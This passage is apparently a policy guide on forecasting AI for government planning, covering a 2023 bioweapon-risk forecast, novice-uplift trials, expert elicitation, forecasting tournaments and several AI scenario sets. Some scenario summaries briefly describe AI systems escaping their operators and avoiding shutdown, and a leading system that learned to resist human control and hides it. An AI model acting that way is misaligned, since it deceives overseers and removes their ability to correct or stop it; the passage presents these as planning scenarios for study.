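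Two to three years after the July 2023 hearing was July 2025 to July 2026. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than it had used before. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* describes separate AI systems that check what users ask and what the model answers, and block a narrow class of material related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It also describes more than 100 security controls that make the model harder to steal, including limits on how fast data can leave the company's computers.

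Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed the protections. Its policy requires them when a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, and also when the company cannot show that the model is safely below that level. Anthropic had been able to show this for its previous model. The decision therefore confirms that by the start of Amodei's window the company could no longer easily rule the danger out, but it does not confirm his forecast that AI could fill in all the missing pieces. The evidence is also not independent, since the same company made the forecast and decided on the safeguards.

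The condition also makes the warning hard to test, because Anthropic did put guardrails in place. The absence of an attack would not show that Amodei was wrong, and may partly be a result of the warning. A fair test has to use models without the safeguards. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran one between June and August 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to complete a series of practical tasks, chosen to model skills that could also be misused. They randomly assigned 76 people to a group that could use the internet but no AI, and 77 to a group that could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters off.

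Of the people with AI, 5.2% finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it. However, the people with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect, because only nine people finished the core tasks. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

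Results differ for work done at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang (2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet, on eight sets of biology problems that need no laboratory. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate. Four of the sets also had results from experts working without AI, and the novices with AI did better than the experts on three.

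Amodei had written mainly about missing knowledge, and the forecast looks accurate if read that way. If "all the missing pieces" includes manual skill, the evidence from the summer of 2025 counts against the forecast. But that summer was only the start of the forecast window, and models improved a great deal over the following year, so neither study settles what the models of July 2026 could do.

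A forecast of "substantial risk" cannot be scored exactly because it doesn't give a probability. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. If the event did not happen, the forecast would score a very good 0.04 if "substantial" meant 20%, but 0.36 if it meant 60%, which is worse than the 0.25 anyone could get by answering 50%.

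The reasoning behind the date was loose too. Amodei attributed progress to more chips, faster chips and better algorithms, and gave a growth rate for each. Multiplied together, they imply that the power of AI systems grows between 6-fold and 20-fold a year. That is about 32-fold over two years at the slow rate and 8,000-fold over three years at the fast one. In his testimony, Amodei did not say how much growth would supply the missing steps, so a senator could not have worked out the date from the numbers.

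A committee clerk could have fixed much of this by writing to Amodei after the hearing. The clerk could have asked him for the probability that, by July 2026, an independent trial would show novices with an unprotected model completing an agreed set of harmless tasks at least twice as often as novices with only the internet. Sending the question would have cost little, but the committee would have had to pay for the trial. Witnesses may also be more timid when answering a precise question than when testifying, or may decline to answer.

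### From opinions to a probability

Elicitation is a structured way to get judgements like this from a group. The hospital decision from the previous section can serve as an example.

The team first writes a question that will have a clear answer, such as "By 30 June 2029, will AISI report that an AI system broke into a test copy of our software, without human help, in at least half of its attempts?" This question has a date, a threshold and a named body that will decide the answer. "Will AI be good at hacking by 2029?" would be too vague. The team would need AISI to agree to run the test, because the question is useless if nobody plans to report the result. The team should also ask a question that will be answered before the budget in June 2027, to get an early idea of which experts are judging well.

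Forecasting questions that can be scored clearly are harder to write than they look. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January 2026 prediction that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By the summer, AI was proving one theorem after another and the prediction seemed to have failed, but when the author scored it, the result was "a bit more ambiguous".

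Next, each expert writes down a probability in private. If they talk first, junior people tend to move towards the most senior person's view, and the team ends up with one opinion instead of several. The experts then exchange their reasons, ideally anonymously, and revise their estimates in private. Finally, the team combines the revised estimates.

Here are five invented estimates for the hospital question:

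| | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 5% | 10% |
| Expert B | 10% | 25% |
| Expert C | 15% | 30% |
| Expert D | 20% | 40% |
| Expert E | 90% | 85% |
| Mean | 28% | 38% |
| Median | 15% | 30% |

The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by five, and the median is the middle estimate. Without Expert E, the mean and the median before the discussion would both be 12.5%. E's answer more than doubles the mean but has little effect on the median, which would still be 15% if E had answered 50%.

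Using the mean rather than the median can change the decision. Suppose that replacing the software costs £100 million more than monitoring it, and would prevent £500 million of damage if criminals get such a system. Replacement is then worth the money if the probability that they get one is above 20%. The first mean is above 20% and the first median is below it.

The ministry can't choose between the two averages by formula, because the right choice depends on why E is so confident. E may be stubborn, in which case the median is safer. But suppose E has watched a current model break into similar software in a private test that the others didn't know about. When they hear about it, they raise their estimates, and both averages then support replacement. The team should give the minister both averages, the full range and E's reason, which officials can check.

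A good elicitation of this kind takes perhaps two or three weeks, mostly to word the questions and find experts. A government can easily finish one in time to inform a budget, but not in time to respond to an emergency.

### How accurate experts have been about AI

The largest scored test so far began in 2022, when the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included 89 experts in fields such as AI and biosecurity and 80 superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers, finishing in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

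By the time the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Four of those were about how well AI would do on tests. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened.

| What happened | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
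| Score reached on MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, but these errors were not independent, because language models improved faster than almost anyone expected and this affected every question. The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the true figure was 0.01 million. So a ministry has some reason to adjust experts' AI forecasts upwards, but should not assume that experts underestimate every new technology.

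Across all 38 questions, experts forecasting in their own field and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. A team that can't recruit enough AI specialists can therefore add good general forecasters and lose little accuracy on short-term questions. But the superforecasters' record on the four AI questions is a reason not to rely on them alone.

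The median forecast was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average forecaster and one in the top sixth. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that continued the current trend, and even the median did not beat the trend rule. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which favours such rules. Still, a team should put a simple projection, such as the one for task length, next to its panel's answer and ask the panel to explain any difference.

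The tournament did not show whose long-term forecasts to believe. People who had been accurate on the short-term questions did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the risk of human extinction by 2100. Expertise also does not seem to help in predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions in which experts and non-experts gave similar dates.

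The institute's continuing panel shows that specialists disagree widely. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked experts how likely it was that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which are seven famous problems in mathematics. The median answer was 60%. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave about 81% or more, and another quarter about 30% or less.

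AI-assisted work then produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, in November 2026. A 60% chance by 2040 is about 6% a year if the chance is constant, and most experts probably expected it to start lower and rise. The forecast got the direction right, but the median expert would have been very surprised by the date, and timing matters more than direction for planning two to three years ahead.

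Murphy and colleagues also found that about half of the variation in the answers came from experts disagreeing with one another, and about half from each expert's own uncertainty. A panel that collects only one best guess from each person misses that uncertainty. The team can capture it by asking for a low, a middle and a high estimate, but this makes the questionnaire about three times as long.

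The employment ministry needs forecasts of AI's effects rather than test scores, so a different panel would suit it. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts of how AI will affect the US economy. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published the study, so public bodies are already supporting this kind of work.

### AI systems as forecasters

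AI systems can now make forecasts themselves. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that in October 2025 OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a Brier score of 0.101 on ForecastBench, a continuing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute. That was better than the typical member of the public but worse than the superforecasters' 0.081. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

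The institute cautioned that it had last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Dominus (2026) pointed out another problem in *The Copier Line*. The test is designed to take about half of its questions from prediction markets, and it gives forecasters the current market price. Of 527 forecasters in the test by August 2026, 442 did worse than the price they had been given, and none reliably did better. A system could score well on these questions by copying the price, so its scores on them are weak evidence of how it would do on a question that no market has priced, such as one about a particular country's hospitals.

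Metaculus, a forecasting platform, makes a more direct comparison. It enters ten professional forecasters as a team against a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the AI team's average score per question relative to the professionals, where 0 would be a tie:

| Season | AI team compared with professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
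| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Individual professionals still took the top four places when Wilson ranked people and AI systems together. Opinion has changed as fast as the scores. The forecaster de Neufville wrote that language models could not compete with the best people, then concluded a year later in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) that they were close. De Neufville noted in late August that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the summer's Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone.

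The main benefit for a ministry is that an AI system can answer hundreds of questions every week and keep updating its answers. A human panel could then concentrate on the 10 or 20 answers that matter most to the decision. Wilson found that a team of all 274 AI entrants scored 12 points below the professionals, far worse than the team of ten, so the ministry would have to choose its systems carefully.

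These contests mostly use questions that resolve within months. Nobody has yet scored today's AI systems on questions two or three years ahead, because not enough time has passed. Some of the best systems also come from companies whose progress a government may want to forecast, so using them raises the same worry as asking the companies' executives.

### Interested witnesses, narrow panels and false agreement

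People who build advanced AI know things about unreleased models that nobody else does, and they have money at stake. Their financial interests can conflict. A warning about dangerous AI also advertises how powerful the product is, and strict rules may hurt small competitors more than large ones. One participant in a meeting of the OECD's group argued that large companies often drive the discussion of AGI to help them raise money. But Amodei told the senators that rigorous safety standards might slow AI development substantially, which would have cost Anthropic money. A financial motive is a reason to check a claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false.

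Companies can shape the evidence as well as the testimony. Sarma and colleagues describe how Meta entered a version of a model in a public ranking that was tuned for pleasant conversation and differed substantially from the version it released. They also report that outside testers often measure much lower scores than developers announce.

Excluding company staff would remove the conflict of interest, but the committee would lose the people who have seen the newest systems. A committee does better to require declarations of interest from every witness and have a testing institute repeat any result that matters to the decision. Repeating a test can take weeks of skilled work and needs the company's cooperation. Declarations take little effort, but they only alert readers to a possible bias. De Neufville's article, for instance, discloses work with a company that sells AI forecasts. Good Judgment's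 *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) disputes how the Forecasting Research Institute summarised its panel's views on when AI would match superforecasters. Good Judgment itself sells superforecasters' forecasts.

Honest and disinterested people can be wrong about their own experience too. Sarma and colleagues cite a trial in which experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. A ministry that asks its staff whether AI saves them time should also measure how long some of the work takes.

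The people on a panel may also be too similar to one another. In spring 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a US think tank, surveyed its members and partner institutes about the state of AI in 2035 and received 362 responses. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports that 84% of those who described themselves lived in North America and 41% were 65 or older. In the same group, 39% rated themselves as familiar with the technical side of AI, while 73% called themselves familiar with or expert in international relations.

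Answers differed widely by age. Overall, 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens. But only 32% of those aged 65 or older expected two or three, compared with 61% of those aged 35 to 49. Without the oldest group, about 57% expected two or three, which reverses the majority. The overall result therefore partly reflects the age of CFR's members, and a government that read only the total could miss this.

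To avoid this, a team can set quotas before it sends invitations, for example a third from companies, a third from universities and a third from people who would use the technology or be harmed by it. Recruiting will take longer, and people without a company salary may need payment. One member of the OECD's group suggested surveying more academics and campaigners because governments already consult industry regularly.

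Averages can also suggest agreement where none exists. CFR's respondents placed themselves on a scale from 0 to 100 for how many actors will build advanced AI. Their answers clustered towards the two ends, with only 10% between 40 and 60. An average near the middle would reflect few respondents' views, and a plan based on it might fail in both of the futures respondents expected. More than 80% were pessimistic about countries agreeing on common rules, and the answers to that question formed a single cluster. The respondents' agreement on this question deserves more trust, partly because it is the subject they know best.

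A summary of a survey can report agreement that the survey did not find. Brandt and Segal reported that more than 70% of respondents thought a serious AI accident would push countries towards common rules. In the shorter version for general readers, CFR wrote that more than 70% consider an accident the most likely trigger for change. The survey had asked what effect an accident would have, not whether an accident was the most likely trigger.

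Teams can guard against this by publishing the whole distribution of answers with the exact wording of the question. For important disputes, some OECD members proposed a method in which opponents keep debating until they all accept one description of their disagreement as fair. This can take months, and it gives the minister two or three conflicting accounts, which are harder to use than a single number.

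## Building a set of scenarios

When a panel of experts splits into two camps, a planning team can keep both views by writing a scenario for each. But experts on AI disagree about several things at once, including how capable it will become, who will control it and how fast employers will adopt it. Five disagreements with two sides each produce 32 possible scenarios, more than any minister will read, so the team has to choose a few to write.

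### How GO-Science chose its first five scenarios

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) explains how officials made that choice in 2023. They worked quickly because the results had to feed into the Bletchley Park summit that November. With help from more than 70 experts, they listed 27 uncertainties, such as whether AI would learn to improve itself. They then grouped these into five "critical uncertainties", meaning uncertain factors that matter greatly to the outcome. Every scenario included the trends that the experts felt surer about, such as further improvement in the leading models.

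The team gave each critical uncertainty two extreme outcomes for 2030:

- Capability: AI that only responds when a person asks, or an early form of AGI that can set its own goals.
- Access: a few large companies control the best systems, or small firms and open-source developers have them too.
- Safety: safety measures keep pace with AI, or they fall behind.
- Use: AI is part of many daily activities, or people and businesses use it much less.
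- Global cooperation: countries align their rules and share resources, or they go separate ways amid more conflict.

The Government Office for Science called this version "unrealistically binary", but it made the next step manageable. Five factors with two outcomes each give 32 combinations. To reduce that number, the team used morphological analysis, in which planners list the possible values of each factor and remove the combinations that contradict themselves. The more familiar method crosses two factors to make four futures, which is easier to explain but leaves out the other factors.

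Planners do not have to judge each combination as a whole. They compare outcomes in pairs, and there are 40 pairs to check here. Suppose they decide that AI cannot remain weak and also be in heavy use. This fixes two of the five factors and leaves three free, so the decision removes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations, a quarter of the total. A later exclusion usually removes fewer, because some of its eight have already gone. The exclusions in this table are invented:

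| Outcomes judged impossible together | Newly removed | Still left |
|---|---|---|
| Low capability and high use | 8 | 24 |
| Low capability and low safety | 4 | 20 |
| Low safety and high cooperation | 4 | 16 |
| High cooperation and open access | 3 | 13 |

The real process also ended with 13 combinations. As the example shows, as few as four decisions can narrow the set that far, so each one needs care. Excluding low capability with low safety, on the grounds that weak AI should do less damage, would have ruled out a future that GO-Science chose three years later, in which AI progress slows and poorly secured systems still cause serious harm. A team should therefore exclude a pair only if the two outcomes contradict each other, not merely because they are unlikely to occur together. It should also write down the reason for each exclusion, so that somebody can restore the pair later.

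Experts then voted on the 13 to find five that were sufficiently diverse and interesting. A vote is quick and gives experts a stake in the result, but people who vote for scenarios one at a time may pick several that resemble each other. There are 1,287 ways to choose five from 13, and nobody compares them all. Finally, the team wrote a full narrative for each scenario and replaced the two extremes with scores from 1 to 5:

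| Factor (2023 set) | AI Disappoints | AI "Wild West" | AI Disrupts the Workforce | Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Unpredictable Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Access | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Use | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Cooperation | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", developers release powerful open-source models that cause harm through accidents and misuse. In "AI Disrupts the Workforce", companies automate jobs with capable but specialised systems, which leads to a public backlash. In the "Wild West" scenario, so many groups run moderately capable systems that the authorities cannot keep up. In the "Knife's Edge" scenario, one system may have become so general that nobody can test it for every use. In "AI Disappoints", progress is slow and investors move on.

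The table also shows gaps in the set. Cooperation never scores above 3, so a department could not use the set to test how its plans would fare if countries worked together closely. Access is always at one extreme or the other, although a middle case, such as a world with a dozen strong developers, is easy to imagine.

### The 2026 revision

In June 2026 GO-Science published a new set of scenarios. Peer reviewers had pointed out that the old "use" factor mixed up how widely people use AI with what it does to their jobs, so the team made labour displacement a sixth critical uncertainty. The team also moved limits on computing power and data into the capability factor, because these affect capability most directly.

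Each factor now has a scale from 1 to 5 that covers the plausible range for 2030. Even a score of 1 means AI much better than that of mid-2026 for capability, and widespread use for adoption. The scores are therefore not comparable with those of 2023.

Six factors with five levels each give 15,625 combinations. Ruling out one pair of levels from different factors removes only 625 of them, or 4%, compared with a quarter when each factor has two levels. Planners would have to check 375 pairs and could still be left with thousands of combinations, so the final set depends heavily on judgement. GO-Science combined research with workshops for officials from 13 departments and agencies, then had outside experts review the drafts.

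Each of the five scenarios follows one of three paths for AI capability. By 2030, AI either outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks, matches most people at most of them, or outperforms experts at virtually all of them. In the next table, a high security score is favorable, but a high displacement score means that AI replaces many workers.

| 2026 scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
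|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

These scores come from the narratives. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, which looks like a slip.

In **Slow Burn**, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and specialised data run short, and current designs reach their limits. AI writes nearly all code but is still poor at open-ended work and original ideas. Businesses adopt it about as slowly as factories adopted electricity. A fall in AI share prices holds back economic growth for a while, and job losses are mostly among junior staff. Cyber defences generally keep up with attacks.

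**Open Frontier** has the same level of capability, but open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, are nearly as good as the best private ones. Small firms benefit, and China becomes the main supplier outside the US and Europe. Criminals also benefit, because AI can run hacking campaigns that last for weeks. Some systems escape their operators' control and avoid being shut down. A department that tracked only the capability score would miss most of this danger.

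In **Augmented Growth**, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month or longer. People still supervise most of the work, partly because the law and public opinion require it and partly because computing power is scarce. Unemployment stays stable and wages rise. After some dangerous incidents, allied countries agree on safety standards, though they struggle to check who is complying.

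In the **Transformation Economy**, AI reaches the same capability in 2029, but two American companies dominate the market and firms use AI mainly to replace staff. Only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones. The resulting fall in spending cancels nearly all the growth AI was expected to bring, and much of the profit leaves the UK.

In **Take-Off**, AI does most of the research needed to build better AI, and from 2029 the leading systems outperform experts at almost everything. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls the best systems, while the public gets versions about six months behind. The leading system has learned during training to resist human control, and it hides this. Developers dismiss the warning signs because they are racing China, and the system ends up running critical infrastructure.

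Pairs of scenarios with equal capability are a strength of this set. Slow Burn and Open Frontier differ mainly in who has the technology, so a reader can see how much that matters. Augmented Growth and the Transformation Economy allow a similar comparison for jobs. Take-Off, the only scenario with the highest capability, also has the worst security and the least cooperation, so an official cannot tell which of its problems come from very capable AI and which come from losing control of it. A department that wants to separate the two could write a second version of Take-Off in which security scores 4.

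### Choices that affect what the scenarios can do

GO-Science left any response by the UK government out of its scenarios. If a scenario already included a new AI law, officials could not use it to compare that law with the alternatives. The omission makes the scenarios less realistic, and GO-Science said in its 2023 report that it was implausible that the government would do nothing until 2030. It is also hard to leave out UK responses consistently. In the Augmented Growth scenario, the allies who agree on safety standards include the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance the UK belongs to, so the UK has presumably agreed to them too.

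Most of the futures are difficult because the scenarios leave out policy. The 2023 team deliberately wrote no largely favourable scenario, because most experts they consulted thought a good outcome would need government action. They also wanted to push officials away from their usual assumptions. Difficult scenarios are good for finding weak points in a plan, but a department that reads only about harm may never ask whether it is ready to use a medical breakthrough or spend the extra tax revenue from a boom. Members of the public who discussed the first set could easily imagine the risks but struggled to grasp the opportunities. GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario in 2026 for balance, which is probably the most useful change in the revision.

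The scenarios also generally assume that more capable AI leads to more adoption. This is a reasonable starting point, since people trust reliable systems more and can use them for more things. But only about a quarter of UK firms used AI in 2026, and fewer than a third of employees in those firms did. Laws, old computer systems and public distrust could keep adoption low even if AI became far more capable. None of the 2026 scenarios covers this, because adoption is 4 or 5 wherever capability is 3 or more. The 2023 set included such a future, with a 5 for capability and a 2 for use, but GO-Science merged it into Take-Off. An employment ministry should put it back, because it may have powerful AI and few job losses.

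GO-Science lists this assumption among the limitations of the set. It also gives several others:

- The six factors do not directly cover effects on society such as loneliness, inequality and education, although the narratives mention some of them.
- Shortages of computing power, data, energy or infrastructure could restrict AI use in many futures, more than the scenarios suggest.
- The link between automation, productivity and growth is uncertain and may not be steady.
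- The scenarios concentrate on job losses and say less about the quality of jobs, how long people stay in them and whether new jobs last.
- Public trust could turn out to be one of the most important influences on adoption, especially if distrust led the government to step in, which the scenarios exclude.
- The scenarios with higher capability rely on expert judgement as well as on trends such as METR's task lengths.

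The limitation about shortages matters most for a plan two or three years ahead. A government can check today how many data centres are under construction and when they will have power, which gives it a better idea of 2029 than most opinions about AI.

### The OECD's four paths

A planner who needs more detail about AI itself may do better with the OECD working paper *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026). It describes four paths that differ only in whether progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. Hobbs and colleagues reviewed the research, projected past trends, interviewed nine specialists and had the OECD's expert group check the drafts. The paper does not represent the official view of the OECD or its members.

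The paper rates AI on nine human abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. The scores for 2030 are hypothetical:

| Ability | Late 2024, and 2030 if progress stalls | Slows | Continues | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Judging its own reasoning | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
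| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Handling objects | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Acting as a robot | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A ministry can use this profile to judge which parts of a job AI could take over. If progress continues, AI in 2030 would be much better at solving problems than at dealing with people or objects, so it would affect an accounts office sooner than a care home. Hobbs and colleagues also describe eight variants in which some abilities advance faster or slower than others. In one, Forgetful AI, systems can plan and create but cannot reliably learn anything new on the job. An employer would therefore be more likely to use such a system for a single project than in a permanent post.

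Unusually, the paper sets out evidence for and against each path. Progress could stall if training larger models stopped bringing gains, but developers have regularly found new methods and would probably find at least a few more by 2030. Progress could accelerate if AI did more of the research, but shortages of energy and computing power might then limit the pace. The paper also gives a precedent for each path. Airliners became much faster between 1930 and 1960 and then stopped improving in speed, while the cost of reading DNA fell faster and faster for two decades. Readers can therefore disagree with a particular step in the argument without having to accept or reject all of it.

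The four paths give the planner almost no information about conditions outside the laboratory, such as who owns the systems, how well criminals can use them or how many jobs disappear. The paper does say that fast technical progress could occur alongside slow public adoption, the combination missing from the 2026 GO-Science set.

The analysis also stops at October 2025. In its scenario where progress stalls, AI in 2030 can complete software tasks that take a person about four hours, but METR's figure for such tasks had already reached 12 hours by the month the paper came out. A team using the set now should base the stall scenario on the systems of late 2026.

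### Everyday life in Canada

Policy Horizons Canada's *Foresight on AI*, published in February 2026, combines 20 insights from the unit's earlier research into four scenarios, instead of using scales or a grid of combinations. In "AI everywhere all at once", sensors and personal assistants follow people through schools, shops and stations, and most people have given up on privacy. "Wired for connection" is about people who rely on AI for advice, friendship and love. In "Algorithms in the shadows", organisations have rushed to install unreliable systems and nobody can find out who is responsible for a mistake. "Automation's ripples and riptides" describes workplaces that lay off staff, discover that the AI does not work and try to hire them back.

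Much of the story is in comics and invented documents. In one comic, an automated screening system shared by landlords rejects a reliable tenant because her brother often visits at night to look after her son. Neither she nor anyone she asks can find out why. In a letter dated January 2035, an insurer offers a customer $8,634.74 after a court case over an unfair pricing system that had run for eight years.

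These examples make it easy for people who know little about AI to join the discussion. They also reveal problems that a capability scale would miss. A housing official who reads the comic can ask whether tenants have a right to see and correct such a score. Many of these problems require no advance in AI, so they could occur well within three years.

But the set is a poor guide to timing. Its dated examples are set in 2035, and Policy Horizons Canada does not say how capable AI is in each scenario or what would have to happen first. The four futures could all happen together, since they describe different parts of life. A defence or finance ministry would need another set, because none of the four is about a sudden jump in capability or a race between countries.

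### Year-by-year stories with two endings

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, published in July 2025 by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, also uses morphological analysis, but with more and simpler factors. The team started with 25 factors and kept nine, each a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold. These give 512 possible combinations. The team removed those containing implausible pairs or triplets of answers, grouped the rest into about ten types, and revised the types using comments from 20 experts. They left out people working directly for industry to keep commercial interests out of the discussion.

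The published set has five scenarios: the Plateau, Big AI, Diplomacy, Arms Race and Take-off. They split into different endings. Diplomacy, for example, can lead to a "Licensed Utopia" or an "Unstable Pause". The Arms Race originally ended in open conflict, but reviewers argued that the US and China might instead settle into a long rivalry, so the team wrote both endings.

The Centre for Future Generations' set suits a short horizon because it goes year by year. In the GO-Science scenarios, progress slows after 2028 in some futures and jumps in 2029 in others, with few dates in between. A team planning for the middle of 2029 needs to know what happens before then. The Centre also gives numbers for the computing used in the largest training run. In Take-off, it grows 3.5-fold in the first year, and each year's growth factor is 0.9 times the one before. In the Plateau, it grows 2.5-fold in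 the first year, and each growth factor is 0.7 times the one before. If the slowing begins in the second year, the largest run grows about 31-fold over three years in Take-off and about fivefold in the Plateau, so a government could tell the two futures apart within the planning period.

One of the nine factors in these scenarios is a government action, a binding agreement between at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, to restrict the most advanced models. This lets a foreign ministry see what such an agreement might lead to, but makes it harder to compare policies, because some of the scenarios already include the agreement.

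The planner also loses detail about jobs. The team dropped job loss as a factor because they saw it as a result of other factors, mainly how well AI works on its own. This simplifies the scenarios, but an employment ministry still needs to know how much job loss to expect.

The Centre for Future Generations openly explains why it excluded some scenarios, so outsiders can check its reasoning, and one exclusion rests on a mistake. The Centre ruled out a world in which one developer leads everyone by at least a year, the US lead over China is narrow and there is no international agreement. It reasoned that the US lead cannot be narrow if any developer is a year ahead. That is true if the leader is American, but a Chinese company a year ahead of everyone would satisfy both definitions. The exclusion therefore removes one of the futures that would worry Western governments most.

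The team also left out futures in which powerful open-weight models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. They said such futures were not unlikely, only less relevant to policy. A reader who did not know this could conclude from the scenarios that releasing such models always ends badly.

All these sets except the Canadian one, which did not examine speed, found that AI could plausibly progress at very different speeds. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because some of the same people contributed to more than one set. Hamish Hobbs, the lead author of the OECD paper, also advised GO-Science and the Centre for Future Generations, as did Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge. A department that combines several sets should show the result to people who worked on none of them.

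### Should scenarios have probabilities?

None of the four organisations says how likely its scenarios are. GO-Science puts the question outside the scope of its work, and the Centre for Future Generations considered giving likelihoods but decided that they would distract readers from the decisions that lead to each future. Hobbs and colleagues do report that the performance levels their experts expected matched the paths on which progress slows or continues, and that all the experts thought a wide range was plausible.

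Critics object that this lets officials choose the scenario that suits them. A department that has just signed a ten-year contract for office software can plan for Slow Burn and point out that GO-Science calls it plausible and does not rate it less likely than the others. A finance ministry also cannot decide how much to spend on a danger without some idea of how likely it is. In the earlier hospital example, replacing the old software was worth the money if criminals had more than a 20% chance of getting a suitable AI system. A scenario can show what would happen to the hospitals if criminals got one, but not whether the chance is above 20%.

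Defenders of scenarios without probabilities reply that officials are supposed to use the whole set. GO-Science tells them to test a plan against all five scenarios, so a plan that works only in Slow Burn fails in the other four. They also argue that if Slow Burn had a 40% chance and Take-Off 10%, many officials would use those numbers as an excuse to plan for Slow Burn and ignore Take-Off, which could do the most damage.

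The reply is right about how officials should use the scenarios, but somebody has to make them do it, because departments do pick among them. The UK health department adapted three of the five for its own work and left out the two in which progress slows. It kept Take-Off, so it did not choose only comfortable scenarios, but one of the two it left out was Open Frontier, where criminals have the easiest access to capable AI.

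A better argument against giving each story a probability is that the GO-Science scenarios overlap and are very specific. The real future may contain parts of several scenarios, so their probabilities would not add up to 100% in any useful way. Even if each of the six scores in Take-Off independently had a 50% chance, the chance of getting all six would be under 2%. Each added detail can only make a story less likely, though it often makes the story more vivid and so feel more likely.

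*A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), by the political scientist Peter Scoblic and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, proposes a way to combine scenarios with forecasting. Planners first write scenarios without probabilities. They then work out what would probably happen early in each one and turn those events into a set of precise questions with dates. Forecasters give probabilities for those questions and update them. The scenarios help planners find questions they would not otherwise have asked, and the forecasts show which future the world seems to be moving towards.

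The three GO-Science capability paths suit this better than the five stories, because only one of the paths can be true in 2030. Suppose a team asks whether METR will report a task length of at least 160 hours, a working month, by the end of 2027. The team writes down how likely it thinks each path is, and how likely a "yes" would be on that path. All the numbers here are invented:

| Capability path | Probability now | Chance of "yes" on this path | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
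|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows | 30% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
| Continues | 50% | 70% | 58% | 37.5% |
| Takes off | 20% | 95% | 32% | 2.5% |

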